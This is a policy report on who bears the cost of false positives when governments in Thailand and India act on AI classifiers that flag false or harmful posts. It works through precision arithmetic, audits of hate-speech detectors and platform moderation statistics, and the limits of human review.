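# Who bears the cost of false positives when governments act on AI truth classifiers

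## What a truth classifier is and how a government comes to act on one

A truth classifier is software that scores or labels a statement, an image or a video as false, misleading or manipulated. Fact-checking groups and social media companies have used such software for years, mostly to pick out the few posts that a person should review. Governments now want it too. Thailand's digital ministry, the Indian state of Karnataka and the police of two Indian cities have bought, built or announced systems that scan public posts and alert officials to suspect ones. In India, an official can follow an alert with a legal demand that the platform take the post down.

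Some alerts will be wrong, and when officials act on them, they harm the person who wrote the post, the people who would have read it, the platform, or the state itself. Who is harmed depends partly on what the software measured and partly on how many people had a chance to stop the mistake. An unread score does little harm, so this report follows the verdict, meaning the label someone acts on, whether a machine or an official gave it.

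### What the software measures

A truth classifier measures something that tends to go along with falsehood, rather than inspecting the hospital or bank account that a post is about. The common designs differ in what they measure.

The simplest method is matching, in which software compares each new post with claims that fact-checkers have already investigated. It converts text into strings of numbers, built so that sentences with similar meanings get similar numbers, and if a post's numbers are close enough to those of a checked claim, it gives the post the same verdict. For pictures and video, it uses a fingerprint that survives cropping. Network-18, an Indian broadcaster, told a parliamentary inquiry that AI tools can spot duplicate claims across platforms, which lets fact-checkers concentrate on new ones (Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology, *Review of Mechanism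 to Curb Fake News*, 2025). Because matching measures only resemblance, it can't assess a claim that nobody has checked, and it may wrongly match a post that quotes a false claim in order to correct it.

Other classifiers learn from examples. Engineers collect thousands of posts that people have labelled true or false, and a program works out which features go with which label: word choice, punctuation, the age of the account, how fast a post spreads and through whom. The News Broadcasters and Digital Association (NBDA), an Indian industry body, gave the committee the example of "obvious deviations from journalistic norms". The program then returns a probability for each new post. In the Genetic Literacy Project's *AI tools designed to combat misinformation may actually promote it*, Dorsaf Sallami, who studied these detectors for her doctorate at the Université de Montréal, explains that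 they don't check facts as a journalist would. A true story in clumsy capitals can score as badly as an invented one, and a carefully written lie can pass. Sallami also describes a "ground truth problem". Experts disagree about which news is fake, whereas everyone agrees on which pictures show a cat, so the labels that the program learns from are themselves in dispute.

A language model with a search tool can do something closer to checking. The software picks out the checkable sentence in a post (ClaimBuster, which the Editors Guild of India mentioned to the committee, does this step) and searches a collection of documents for relevant passages. The model then compares the sentence with the passages and returns "supported", "refuted" or "not enough evidence". The result measures agreement between the post and the collection. India's Ministry of Information and Broadcasting told the committee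 that AI could not yet handle anything as complicated as fact-checking because it works from information already on the internet. Models have improved a good deal since, so that objection is partly out of date, but even a better model can't check an event that no document yet records. The result also depends on who chose the documents, since a checker that searches only ministry press releases will return "refuted" for whatever the ministries deny.

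Detectors of manipulated media examine the file rather than the statement. They look for traces of editing or synthesis, such as lip movements that don't match the sound or image noise that differs between two parts of a frame. C-DAC, a state computing research body, has built a prototype in Hyderabad and Kolkata with money from India's electronics ministry. Such a detector can show at most that somebody altered the file. It flags a dubbed comedy clip but passes a genuine photograph of an old flood with a new, false caption.

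The case for having such tools is serious. The NBDA's representative told the committee about AI-made videos in which he appears to sell a diabetes medicine. A doctor whose face the makers had also used told him that people had fallen ill from the medicine. The representative said that two or three of every 15 or 20 such videos were taken down. Each of the others is a false negative, meaning a false or unlawful post that the system misses, and false negatives also harm people.

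All these designs produce a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold score above which the operator acts on a post. With a lower threshold, the software catches more of the fake medicine videos but also flags more honest posts. Unless the software improves, the operator can reduce either kind of mistake only by making more of the other.

### From a flag to a removal

In an invented case, a nurse in a small Karnataka town accurately posts that the dialysis machines at the government hospital have been idle for four days because the state hasn't paid the repair company. Monitoring software picks up the post because it touches a sensitive topic and is spreading fast, scores it above the threshold, and sends an alert. Nobody in government has read the post yet. The human decisions at this stage came earlier, when someone chose the topics, the threshold and the reference documents.

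Once the alert reaches an official, a person can decide how to respond. With enough time, the official might phone the ward, but the time may be short. India's central government departments are forming Quick Response Teams to examine misleading posts about their own work, check them with the government's fact-check unit and answer, ideally within two hours of detection, according to Senjo (2026), in *Govt forms quick response teams to combat fake news on social media*. The teams' stated job is to answer posts, a milder step than deleting them. Still, two hours is long enough to ask the health department's press office and probably too short to send anyone to look at the machines. The Press Information Bureau, the government's press office, set up the fact-check unit in November 2019 to deal with fake news about the Government of India. The unit also relies on officials, verifying stories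 with authorised sources in the ministries, as the government told the Parliament of India.

If the official concludes that the post is false, the next step may be a takedown order, a demand by a state body that a platform remove or block particular content. In India, these orders have force because Section 79 of the Information Technology Act gives platforms a safe harbour, which protects them from liability for what their users post if they meet certain conditions. One condition is that the platform removes unlawful material when a court orders it to or the government notifies it. A law like this, which makes a platform liable if it leaves unlawful content up after notice, is a takedown law. The Indian news site The Wire obtained the user manual for Sahyog, the home ministry's portal for these orders, and found that they pass directly from agency to company, so the nurse's post could be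 removed without a judge seeing it.

A moderator at the platform may read the order and think it mistaken, but the company risks its safe harbour if it refuses and loses only one nurse's post if it complies. The likely result is over-removal, the removal of lawful content because of a legal duty, an order or the fear of liability. A government may also make a request instead of issuing an order. Thailand's digital minister said in August 2025 that he would seek the platforms' cooperation against false information, and the companies he met agreed to measures, according to Nation Thailand's *DES seeks help from social media platforms to counter fake news* (2025). A request leaves the moderator more room to refuse, at least formally.

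Large platforms also run matching systems, software that finds copies or near-copies of content already marked for removal. Fact-checkers use the same technique to recognise old claims, but they label the copies instead of removing them. Suppose a friend has reposted the nurse's words, a local news page has quoted them under a photograph of the ward, and a neighbour has shared a screenshot and asked whether anyone can confirm it. The software can take down all of these without anybody reading them, repeating any mistake the official made about the original.

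The nurse finds her post gone and may not receive a notice. Due process is the notice, reasons, hearing and impartial decision that the state owes a person before or after it acts against them, and on this route she may get none of it. Her colleagues may then decide not to post from the ward. When people withhold lawful speech for fear of a penalty or removal, it is called a chilling effect, and no log records it because the posts are never written.

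The official and the moderator could each have stopped this mistake. But each needs time, information and the freedom to say no in order to make a real decision, and an agency can employ both without giving them much of any of these.

### Systems in use, and systems on paper

Governments announce these systems well before they use them. Thailand's Anti-Fake News Center is the clearest example. Before it opened in November 2019, the technology minister promised that AI would vet online news, according to Coconuts' *Thailand's 'Fake News Center' will use AI to vet online news*. Years later, the Bangkok Post's *Digital ministry to use AI to sniff out fake news* reported that the ministry was still "looking to use" AI to verify reports. In February 2026, the ministry's permanent secretary again described AI verification as a future step, according to Thairath's *DE Ministry Reports Over 864 Million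 Fake News Alerts* (2026).

The centre uses social listening, a marketing technique in which software searches public posts for chosen words and tracks how often people use them. The Thaiger's *Thailand mobilises 400 agencies to combat fake news and scams* describes it as a filter on public posts. According to Pattaya Mail's *Thai Anti-Fake News Center flags online scams and health misinformation*, most of the centre's flags come from these tools, and a smaller number come from the public through the messaging app LINE, Facebook or the website. Government agencies then check the flagged items. When a Facebook page offered farm jobs abroad, for example, the Department of Employment confirmed that the company had no licence. Some flagged items turn out to be true, and the centre publishes them as such.

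The Thai centre's system flags items for staff to look into, and the staff give the verdict. The centre is therefore a poor guide to how AI truth verdicts behave, but a fair guide to how checking can depend on government sources. Thairath reports that the centre uses these as its primary reference, and replacing its staff with a language model would not change that.

Karnataka has moved in the other direction, towards less human involvement, though also mostly on paper. In 2023 the state announced an Information Disorder Tackling Unit and invited independent fact-checking agencies to staff it. If the fact-checkers found a suspect post themselves, a state-appointed contact person had to approve the check before it began. Deccan Herald's *Here's how Karnataka plans to fight hate speech, fake news* reports that Jency Jacob, managing editor of the fact-checking outlet BOOM, objected that no newsroom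 can be independent with a government nominee as gatekeeper. The unit ran a 90-day pilot on its own website, according to The News Minute's *Karnataka to hold consultations before finalising fake news bill*.

By June 2025 the plan belonged to the police. Chetan, in *In a first, Karnataka cops to deploy agentic AI*, described AI agents that would scan public parts of the internet and flag harmful content for human operators to review. As accuracy improved, the agents would also make some decisions alone, including removing content. The officer in charge acknowledged that advanced AI sometimes produces false conclusions, and said human oversight would continue after deployment. That is hard to reconcile with agents removing content alone, unless oversight means reviewing removals afterward.

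On 5 February 2026, Karnataka's cabinet approved the Social Media Analytics Solution for Rs 67.26 crore (672.6 million rupees, roughly seven or eight million US dollars). The Home Department is to run it in all 31 districts, and it is meant to trace where a post came from and notify the authorities, according to Deccan Herald's *Karnataka Cabinet clears Rs 67 crore AI-driven software to track fake news* (2026). The News Minute lists real-time alerts, maps of threats by location, and detection of hate speech, deepfakes and networks of automated accounts. Some of these functions examine files, and others measure spread. The law minister, H. K. Patil, also promised fact-checking but did not explain what claims would be checked against.

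Patil told reporters that the system would work without human interference and that no party or government would benefit. He may have meant only that politicians wouldn't interfere, not that the software would issue verdicts automatically. The rest of his account supports this reading, since he described software that assesses and alerts while authorities act under existing laws, with a dedicated law possibly to come later. He also exempted mainstream news outlets, so the system's mistakes will fall on individuals and small digital publishers, who have the fewest lawyers.

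As of July 2026, the state still seemed some way from using any of this. News Arena India's *Karnataka plans fake news crackdown unit* (2026) described the tackling unit, with special contact points at the platforms, as something the government had yet to set up, and didn't mention the analytics software.

The examples of AI now in use that leads to removals come from Indian city police, whose tools mainly target harmful content and only secondarily false content. Hyderabad's police use SOCEYE, which sorts posts into high, medium and low risk and helps officers report objectionable ones to the platforms, according to The Siasat Daily's *Hyderabad police launches AI tool 'SOCEYE' to tackle harmful online content*. Deccan Chronicle's *City police launch AI surveillance app* reports that the tool flagged 85 posts about one local incident and 126 about another during its pilot, and that takedowns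 followed. According to Tech Observer, the force also has a contract for Blura Saga, a product meant to identify misinformation. It is unclear how the two tools are related.

Nagpur's police monitor social media with Garuda Drushti, whose categories include religious sentiment, political activity and threats to VIPs. They use Section 79 to ask platforms to remove posts that break the law, according to The Hitavada's *Takes flight Nagpur Police bolster social media monitoring*. Fartode (2025), in *Garuda Drushti*, lists misinformation among the system's targets and reports that soon after launch the police had reviewed 30,108 accounts and flagged 643 posts. The examples from these two cities show that the chain from AI flag to removal already works in practice. They provide much less evidence of how often software misjudges truth, because detecting hate speech and threats is a different task.

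In its 2025 review, the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology recommended a "balanced approach" in which officials use AI tools with human oversight. This was looser than the information ministry's view that AI could flag potentially fake or misleading content, which people should then review as a second layer of monitoring. Oversight can also happen after a post is removed. A supervisor who samples last month's removals is exercising oversight, but by then the nurse's post has been down for a month.

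The same committee returned to the subject in March 2026, this time asking for AI tools that track misinformation trends in real time and for coordination with platforms to remove misleading content faster, The Wire reports. Faster removal leaves less time for review, and the committee didn't explain how an agency should manage both.

### Four ways for a verdict to be wrong

A false positive is a post that someone mistakenly treats as false or as unlawful. These two mistakes hardly differ for spam or stolen films, but they do for truth, because most falsehoods break no law and a careless verdict can still be correct. Four errors are worth keeping separate. The examples are invented except where a source is named.

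The nurse's post is the plainest case, a true statement that is marked false. It is also a claim about the body that judges it. The health department's register may still list the machines as working because nobody has updated it, and anyone who checks the post against the register will mark it false in good faith.

India's information ministry proposed to the committee that its own fact-check unit handle fake news about the government and that the media regulate themselves on everything else. This would give the state the final word in disputes where it is a party. The government knows better than anyone whether it issued a circular announcing that banks will close for five days, but it isn't a neutral judge of a dispute over an unpaid repair bill. Karnataka's draft misinformation law has a similar problem. It would create a six-member authority with power to block content, made up of a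 minister, two legislators, a senior civil servant and two social media company representatives chosen by the state, according to South First's *Karnataka Cabinet approves AI-driven Social Media Analytical Solution to check fake news* (2026). A former chairman of the Press Council of India, whose definition of fake news the committee quotes, thought government action acceptable only if an independent statutory body decides what is true.

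Sometimes a post is judged false for a claim it never asserted. A comedian may joke that the state will charge for the air in public parks from April, or a reporter may repeat a politician's false figure in order to correct it. The Editors Guild told the committee that AI often struggles to tell satire from misinformation when tone or audience is ambiguous. Newer models are better at this, but when someone shares a joke as a screenshot, the software receives it without the page that showed it was a joke. Legal definitions can make the problem worse. In Karnataka's draft, as South First quotes it, the definition of misinformation exempts satire, opinion and parody, but the separate definition of fake news does not. The fake news definition also includes "misquotation" without requiring intent to mislead, so it could cover a reporter who clumsily shortens a minister's sentence. The Committee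 to Protect Journalists, a press freedom group, objected to the draft's vagueness in *Indian state's proposed misinformation law opens door to criminalizing press* (2025).

A verdict can also be right about the facts but wrong about the law. Thailand's centre corrected a tip that salt under the tongue treats a migraine. Even if the tip is worthless, as the centre concluded, sharing it may still be lawful. In that case a correction is fine, but a removal that presents the tip as unlawful is a false positive. Verfassungsblog (2019), surveying Southeast Asia, found that most criminal provisions there require a threat to some public interest, such as national security, public order or elections. Malaysia's 2018 act, since repealed, punished the malicious communication of any false information. In India, the ministry told the committee that no statute defines fake news. The grounds on which a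 platform there must remove content after notice include public order, defamation and incitement, but not falsity by itself.

This error occurs when an official issues the order, and it can occur even if the classifier worked perfectly. TV Today Network, another broadcaster, proposed a definition to the committee that would require an intention to deceive, a factual assertion, the capacity to mislead a reasonable person and a potential for harm. A "false" label falls far short of a legal finding under that definition. None of the four designs measures intention, and an official who issues a takedown order based on the label alone has left most of the requirements unchecked.

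The last error is giving a verdict too early. In a hypothetical factory explosion, the police say a gas cylinder burst, and a resident posts that a chemical tank had been leaking. Two hours later an official marks the post false, and ten days after that inspectors find the leak. The accurate label at two hours was "unverified", and it would have been even if the inspectors had agreed with the police. Premature verdicts are therefore hard to count, because an audit that compares old verdicts with settled facts will catch the resident's case but miss every hasty verdict that turned out to be right. Such confusion is common. Pattaya Mail mentions that accurate and fake versions of one story about mine clearance in Si Sa Ket province circulated together. A two-hour target, like the one for India's response teams, has officials judging posts when the facts are least clear.

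### Error and misuse

If an official knows the nurse is right and marks her post false anyway, the false label is deliberate rather than an error. The nurse can't tell which it was, because in both cases her post is gone, the label is wrong, and she can't see what the official knew.

CPJ (2025) raised the alarm over a monitoring centre in the western Indian state of Maharashtra, where AI is to help sort news coverage of the state government into "positive" and "negative", categories that have nothing to do with truth. The government meant to correct the negative reports. But there is evidence that official fact-checkers don't always behave as their critics expect. In *Official Truths in a War on Fake News* (2021), Schuldt studied more than 2,700 posts from the state fact-checking sites of Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand and found no propagandistic abuse. The sites mostly refrained from defending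 the government excessively and from accusing its opponents, although Singapore's had recently begun to target government critics personally. Schuldt still concluded that the corrections mainly served to keep alive the sense of an omnipresent threat, and so prepared the ground for restrictive laws. The study covers only what officials chose to publish, so it can't show what they ordered platforms to remove.

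One way to test whether an agency's mistakes are honest is to check whether they favour the government, since honest errors ought to fall on posts that flatter it as well as on posts that embarrass it. But mistakes that favour the government don't prove bad faith. Ministries are quicker to deny embarrassing stories than flattering ones, so a checker that depends on ministry sources will favour the government even if nobody intends it. The agency's response when someone points out a mistake is probably better evidence. An agency that made an honest error has a reason to restore the post, while one that meant to silence the nurse has a reason to find another ground for keeping it down. Outsiders can tell the difference only if the agency records who gave each verdict and on what evidence, and someone outside the agency can read those records.

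### Counting wrong verdicts

Suppose a classifier checks 1,000 posts, of which 50 are false. Prevalence, or the base rate, is the share of all posts that are actually false or unlawful, here 5 percent. The software flags 60 posts, of which 40 are false and 20 are fine. Its precision, the share of flagged posts that it flagged correctly, is 40 out of 60, or two thirds. Its false positive rate, the share of acceptable posts that it flags, is 20 out of 950, or about 2 percent. Both figures reflect the same 20 mistakes. A vendor will naturally quote the 2 percent, but a third of the flags an official receives will be wrong.

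"Accuracy" is vaguer than either. Software that never flagged anything would be right about 950 of the 1,000 posts, making it 95 percent accurate. Karnataka's police told Chetan that their earlier tools monitored misinformation with high accuracy, but they gave no figure. The News Minute, South First and Deccan Herald give the price and features in their reports of the 2026 cabinet decision, but no official they quote gives an accuracy figure. Some government elsewhere may publish an error rate for its own system.

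India does publish counts of its central fact-check unit's activity. The unit received 163,597 queries between April 2020 and April 2025 and found 53,155 of them, about a third, relevant and fit for action. According to The Wire, the parliamentary committee asked in March 2026 for quarterly transparency reports on the misinformation the unit identifies, the corrective action it takes and its dealings with platforms. That list doesn't include verdicts the unit got wrong.

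Even a published error rate would need careful reading, because of Sallami's ground truth problem. Somebody has to decide which 50 of the 1,000 posts are false before anyone can count the mistakes. If the ministry decides, and five of the 50 are true statements that it denies, including the nurse's post, then flags on those five go into the table as successes.

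## How often a flag is wrong

In the example of 1,000 posts, one in twenty was false. On a large platform, false or unlawful posts are usually much rarer, and the rarer they are, the larger the share of flags that are wrong. An official who knows only what share of false posts the software catches can't tell what share of its flags are correct.

### The arithmetic of rare posts

Precision depends on the prevalence, the false positive rate and the recall, which is the share of the false posts that the software catches. Prevalence times recall gives the rightly flagged posts as a share of everything scanned. One minus the prevalence, times the false positive rate, gives the wrongly flagged ones. Precision is the rightly flagged posts divided by all the flagged posts:

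precision = (prevalence × recall) / (prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × false positive rate)

Suppose an agency scans 1,000,000 posts, of which 0.3 percent, or 3,000, are false. The software correctly flags 90 percent of the false posts, or 2,700, and misses 300. If it also flags 5 percent of the other 997,000 posts, it adds 49,850 wrong flags, and only about one flag in twenty is correct. If it flags 0.1 percent of them instead, it adds 997 wrong flags, and nearly three in four are correct.

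| False positive rate | Right flags | Wrong flags | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2,700 | 49,850 | 5% | 95.0% |
| 1% | 2,700 | 9,970 | 21% | 99.0% |
| 0.1% | 2,700 | 997 | 73% | 99.9% |
| Software that flags nothing | 0 | 0 | none | 99.7% |

A vendor could truthfully call the software in the top row "95% accurate", since it sorts 949,850 of the million posts correctly. As in the smaller example, software that never flags anything scores higher, so an official can learn almost nothing from this figure about whether a given flag is correct.

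The false positive rate is more useful, provided the official compares it with the prevalence. For half the flags to be right, the software in this example can wrongly flag no more than about 0.27 percent of acceptable posts. For nine flags in ten to be right, the limit is 0.03 percent, or one in every 3,300. Operators can usually get closer to that limit by raising the threshold, but the software then misses more of the posts it should flag. Where they set the threshold depends a good deal on which mistake the law punishes.

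Even an accurate precision figure can mislead, because precision depends on what share of the posts are false. Suppose the vendor tested the 5 percent software on 1,000 posts, half of them false. It would have flagged 450 of the false posts and 25 of the true ones, for a precision of about 95 percent. On the open feed, the same software has a precision of 5 percent. If an agency scanned only posts that users had reported, of which perhaps 30 percent are false, the precision would be about 89 percent. An official therefore needs to know what share of the vendor's test posts were false.

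### Hate speech on one day of Twitter

The 0.3 percent in the example is close to a measured figure, though for hate speech rather than falsehood. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) sampled 540,000 tweets from all 375 million public tweets and retweets posted in 24 hours in September 2022. The sample covered eight languages and four countries where English dominates the platform. Three trained native speakers labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral, and the majority decided. A tweet counted as hateful if it attacked or incited violence against a protected group, such as a religious or ethnic one. Other abuse, which Twitter's hate rules allowed, counted as offensive.

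On average across the eight languages, 0.29 percent of tweets were hateful and 0.025 percent were violently hateful. The hateful tweets totaled roughly 225,000 a day.

Tonneau and colleagues then ran the most downloaded open-source classifiers for each language on the labelled tweets, along with Perspective API, a widely used commercial service that scores text for abuse. Because these detectors return a score, the researchers could try every threshold. No threshold gave both high precision and high recall in any language. A low threshold caught much of the hate but produced many wrong flags, and a high one missed most of the hate. GPT-5.1, a language model from OpenAI, achieved high recall only with very low precision.

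Among the 0.5 percent of tweets with the highest scores, an average of 38 percent were false positives that were offensive and full of swearing but didn't target a protected group. Most of the other errors were tweets that quoted or mentioned hate without expressing it, or whose meaning depended on context or spelling. A truth classifier has the same difficulty with a reporter who repeats a politician's false figure to correct it.

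A well-built system would probably do better. The researchers used the classifiers without further training on Twitter data. GPT-5.1 saw only the text of each tweet and had to answer with a one or zero, so it gave no score that could be used to adjust the threshold for a flag. Its instructions also listed "subtle or implicit negativity" toward a group as hate, which seems broader than the direct attacks and incitement that the annotators looked for, so some of its false positives may reflect disagreement over the definition. Stronger models have appeared since. The numbers are best read as a measure of off-the-shelf performance by the end of 2025.

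The same detectors ranked tweets well, with about half of the hateful ones falling within the top 3.2 percent of scores. In a million tweets at this prevalence, that top group would contain 32,000 tweets, of which about 1,450, or roughly one in 22, would be hateful. Deleting the whole group would remove about 21 non-hateful tweets for every hateful one. The ranking would still help human reviewers, who would otherwise have to read about 345 tweets at random to find a hateful one. Tonneau and colleagues conclude that platforms should use such software to choose which posts people review first, and let those people decide what to do with them.

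A wrong flag does little harm until someone acts on it, and Twitter seems to have rarely acted on flags in 2022. After five months, 80 percent of the hateful tweets were still online. They were only slightly more likely to have disappeared than other tweets, whereas scams were 29 percentage points more likely to disappear than neutral tweets. Tweets that all three annotators had called hateful were just as likely to disappear as those that only one had. Twitter's errors on hate speech were therefore mostly hateful tweets it left online. If a government ordered removals based on the same kind of software, more of the errors would be wrong removals.

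### Platforms that publish their precision

Meta reports much better results for the removals it actually makes. According to its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), precision is above 90 percent on Facebook and above 87 percent on Instagram, and the company wrongly removed less than 0.1 percent of everything people posted. Even so, Nightingale's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'* reports more than 36.5 million false positives on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram, over half a million a day in total. Meta has since published newer figures in the *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

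These results are compatible with the Twitter audit. Meta's total covers every kind of violation, including nudity, which software generally recognises more easily than hate. A platform can also reach high precision by acting only on the clearest cases and missing the rest. Outsiders can examine this trade-off on Bluesky, a smaller social network that publishes its moderation labels. Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, collected 10.6 million labels that the service applied to posts in 2025. They read 1,000 labelled posts and agreed with 83.7 percent of the labels. They then read 1,000 random posts and found 4.5 times as many harmful ones as Bluesky had labelled, which puts its recall, the share of harmful posts it labelled, at about 22 percent.

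Most of the labels were for pornography and were typically applied within about seven seconds, which suggests that software applied them without human review. The label "rude" took a median of 8.4 days, which Singh and colleagues take as a sign that people were involved. Judging whether a statement is true is much more like judging rudeness than spotting pornography, so officials shouldn't expect Meta's 90 percent from a truth classifier.

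An error rate can also change after purchase. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) mentions that a bug briefly more than doubled the number of false positives in late 2025. Meta could see this because it keeps measuring. An agency that tests its software only once, before signing the contract, could not detect such a change.

### Errors that depend on the language

One tool can perform very differently for speakers of different languages. For the Twitter sample, Tonneau and colleagues report average precision, a score between 0 and 1 that summarises precision across all thresholds. A detector that ranked tweets at random would score close to the prevalence. Perspective API, the best tool in all eight languages, scored 0.31 in French, 0.28 in Spanish, 0.11 in English, 0.08 in Arabic and 0.02 in Turkish.

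Differences in prevalence can't explain the gap between French and Turkish, because annotators found 181 hateful tweets in a random sample of 30,000 in French and 151 in a sample of the same size in Turkish. Turkish hate doesn't seem harder to define either, since the Turkish annotators agreed with each other more than those in any other language. The tool works much worse in Turkish. Scores also differ among English-speaking countries, at 0.28 for India, 0.10 for Kenya, 0.07 for the United States and 0.05 for Nigeria. These are harder to interpret, because the annotators found more than twice as much hate in the Indian sample, which raises the score by itself. Even so, it would be risky to assume that the tool has one error rate for all English tweets.

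An agency that tries to limit mistakes by acting only when the software is very confident needs confidence to mean the same thing in every language. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) tested this for language models in English and 16 African languages, using general questions rather than claims from social media. A model is well calibrated if about 80 percent of the answers it gives with a confidence of 0.8 are correct. On one set of exam-style questions, the confidence that models stated in words was less well calibrated than the probability they internally assigned to their answers. This was true in the African languages but not in English. A threshold of 0.8 chosen using English examples may therefore let through a different number of mistakes in another language, and the agency won't know without testing in that language.

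Such tests are scarce for many of the languages that governments want to monitor. Most work on checking claims with software has been in English, according to *Automatic Fact-checking in English and Telugu* (2025), which introduced a set of Telugu claims. Telugu is the main language of Telangana, where the Hyderabad police already report flagged posts to platforms. The researchers assembled English claims by hand and translated them into Telugu. That is a sensible way to test whether a model can read Telugu, but it can't show whether the model has any local knowledge of Telangana.

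### Checking claims

A hate speech detector can often work from the post alone, but a claim checker also needs evidence. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) found that even models that can reason at length and search the web need background material that someone has selected for them.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence*, Shah (2026) tested how well language models check claims when the evidence is bad. The experiment paired 190 claims in each of English, German, Greek and Romanian with good evidence, then damaged the evidence in four ways. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that anyone can download, gave the right verdict on 80 percent of the English claims with good evidence, but on only 16.84 percent (32 of 190) when the evidence had misleading edits. Accuracy fell further in languages with fewer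 resources. Translating the Greek and Romanian claims into English closed much but not all of the gap.

Llama 3.1 8B is far weaker than the best current models, and a stronger one would probably be misled by fewer of those edits. But as in the experiment, an official's checker can be given misleading evidence from a trusted source, such as the out-of-date hospital register in the nurse's case. A stronger model may weigh conflicting documents better, though that doesn't help when the register is the only document it has.

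An earlier and much larger test, *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025), also found that models did worse in under-represented languages. It tested five models, including GPT-4o, on claims from a set of 61,500 in 30 languages that fact-checkers had already judged. The models did worse on factual statements than on opinions, and in many cases they refused to answer. All five models are now old.

Fresh news is the hardest case, and there is less evidence on it. *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?* (Glauser, 2026) describes a study of two AI tools that can check posts, Grok and Perplexity. The tools mostly agreed with Community Notes, which are corrections written by ordinary users and shown if people of different politics find them helpful. But the tools rated as true 21 to 28 percent of the posts marked misleading in Community Notes. Cameron Martel of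 Johns Hopkins University told Glauser that AI can be very helpful with well-debunked myths but struggles with unfolding events, because it doesn't yet have a body of information about them. After one helicopter crash, Grok wrongly blamed a trans pilot. Web search helps as reports come in, but reports in the first hours are often wrong.

None of these figures is a false positive rate on an ordinary feed. The 21 to 28 percent figures are miss rates. The claim sets consist of statements that fact-checkers thought worth checking, so they probably contain far more falsehoods than a feed does, and precision measured on them is a poor estimate of precision on a feed. To learn how often a claim checker would flag honest posts, someone would have to run it on a large random sample of posts and check the results by hand, as Tonneau and colleagues did for hate speech.

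### What a better model can and can't change

Better models can greatly reduce the number of wrong flags. In the worked example, cutting the false positive rate from 5 percent to 0.1 percent keeps 48,853 honest posts per million from being flagged. Meta reports a large improvement in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), which describes tests in which new AI systems caught more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as people did while making over 60 percent fewer mistakes.

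When an agency searches for a rarer kind of post, a larger share of its flags will be wrong, even if the software is just as accurate. Suppose it uses software with a 0.1 percent false positive rate to find one rumour that appears in 100 of a million posts. The software catches 90 of them and wrongly flags about 1,000 others, so only about 8 percent of its flags are correct.

No model can settle a claim when the evidence is missing, as with the nurse's idle dialysis machines, which no document records. The best it can do is return "not enough evidence". Future models may get much better at recognising such cases. That would prevent many false positives, but only if the agency accepts "not enough evidence" as a result and doesn't treat it as a failure to reach a verdict.

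Disputed ground truth is a bigger problem, because it affects the measurement as well as the verdict. Meta reported that its estimate of how much adult nudity and sexual activity appears on Instagram rose by about half, from 0.06–0.07 percent to 0.09–0.11 percent, apparently because the company had changed its reviewer training and reviewers labelled the samples differently. The posts may hardly have changed. If trained reviewers' labels can shift that much for nudity, labels for "misleading" will probably shift more.

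Meta is also starting to use AI to help measure how common violations are. This is cheaper and may be more consistent, but if the model that measures violations makes the same mistakes as the model that removes content, those mistakes won't show up in the statistics. Shah found a related problem when an AI judge scored the quality of the models' reasoning. The judge's scores fell more slowly than the accuracy of the verdicts, so an auditor who looked only at the scores would have underestimated the damage.

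### Thailand's weekly funnel

Thailand's Anti-Fake News Center reviewed 158,735 messages in one week and flagged 2,958 for verification, according to the Public Relations Department's *Thailand's DE Flags Fake News and Online Scams in Weekly Review*. Of these, 37 issues needed further review, and government agencies had already verified ten. The department described seven that had drawn public attention, of which two were true, four were false and one was misleading health advice.

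Two of the seven stories were true, but this does not mean the error rate is 29 percent. The centre flags a story to have it checked, and when a flagged story turns out to be true, the check has worked as intended. The seven were also the ones the public noticed, so they may not resemble the other items.

The earlier steps are no more informative. The count begins with messages and ends with issues, and one issue may cover hundreds of messages, so some flagged messages that never became a separate issue may be duplicates. Others may be harmless posts that the software flagged for a keyword, or false posts that nobody had time for. The published counts don't show whether anyone checked a sample of the 155,777 messages that the centre didn't flag, so the number of falsehoods it missed is unknown too.

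Between 29 August and 4 September 2025, the centre found 1.20 million messages, of which 712 needed verification and 166 went to a formal check. It had 62 results back when The Nation published *Fake news on 'Thailand violating ceasefire' sparks public confusion* (2025). The centre picked out about 0.06 percent of messages that week, compared with nearly 2 percent in the other week. Either the news was very different or the centre was counting something else.

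Calculating an error rate would also require someone to decide which verdicts were right. The most widely circulated "fake news" that week was the claim that Thailand had violated its ceasefire with Cambodia. The ministry checked it with the Thai army and the defence ministry, which said it was false. They may well have been correct, but they represented one side of the conflict. The Nation lists 104 of the 166 formal checks under government policy, public administration, morality and national security, where the agency consulted will often have a stake in the verdict.

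An outside body could measure the centre's precision inexpensively by reinvestigating a few hundred posts that the centre had called false, using sources beyond the ministries. Measuring how many false messages the centre misses would cost more, because if 0.3 percent of the discarded messages were false, a random sample of a thousand would contain only about three.

### People as a filter

Officials often answer worries about wrong flags by promising that a person will review them. How much this helps depends on the software. Suppose a reviewer judges nine out of ten posts correctly, whether or not they are false. With the 5 percent software, she approves 2,430 right flags and 4,985 wrong ones, so two thirds of the removals are still mistakes. With the 0.1 percent software, she approves the same 2,430 right flags and about 100 wrong ones, so 96 percent of the removals are correct.

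If three people judge each post independently and the majority decides, about 65 percent of the poor software's removals are correct instead of 33 percent. But real reviewers aren't fully independent, because a sarcastic or quoted remark that fools one is likely to fool the next. The annotators in the Twitter audit were trained native speakers working from written guidelines, yet their agreement was only moderate, at 0.50 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce.

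Time is the main constraint on reviewers. Moderators at large platforms handle 600 to 800 items a day, according to a report that Tonneau and colleagues cite, which leaves 36 to 48 seconds for each. For every million posts scanned, reviewing the poor software's 52,550 flags at 100 an hour would occupy about 66 people for a full day, and reviewing the good software's 3,697 would occupy five. Those figures cover only reading a post and comparing it with a rule. If checking a claim takes half an hour of searching and phoning, the same work would take nearly 3,300 people for the poor software and about 230 for the good one. An agency without that many people will let its reviewers decide in seconds, which leaves no time to call the hospital about the nurse's post.

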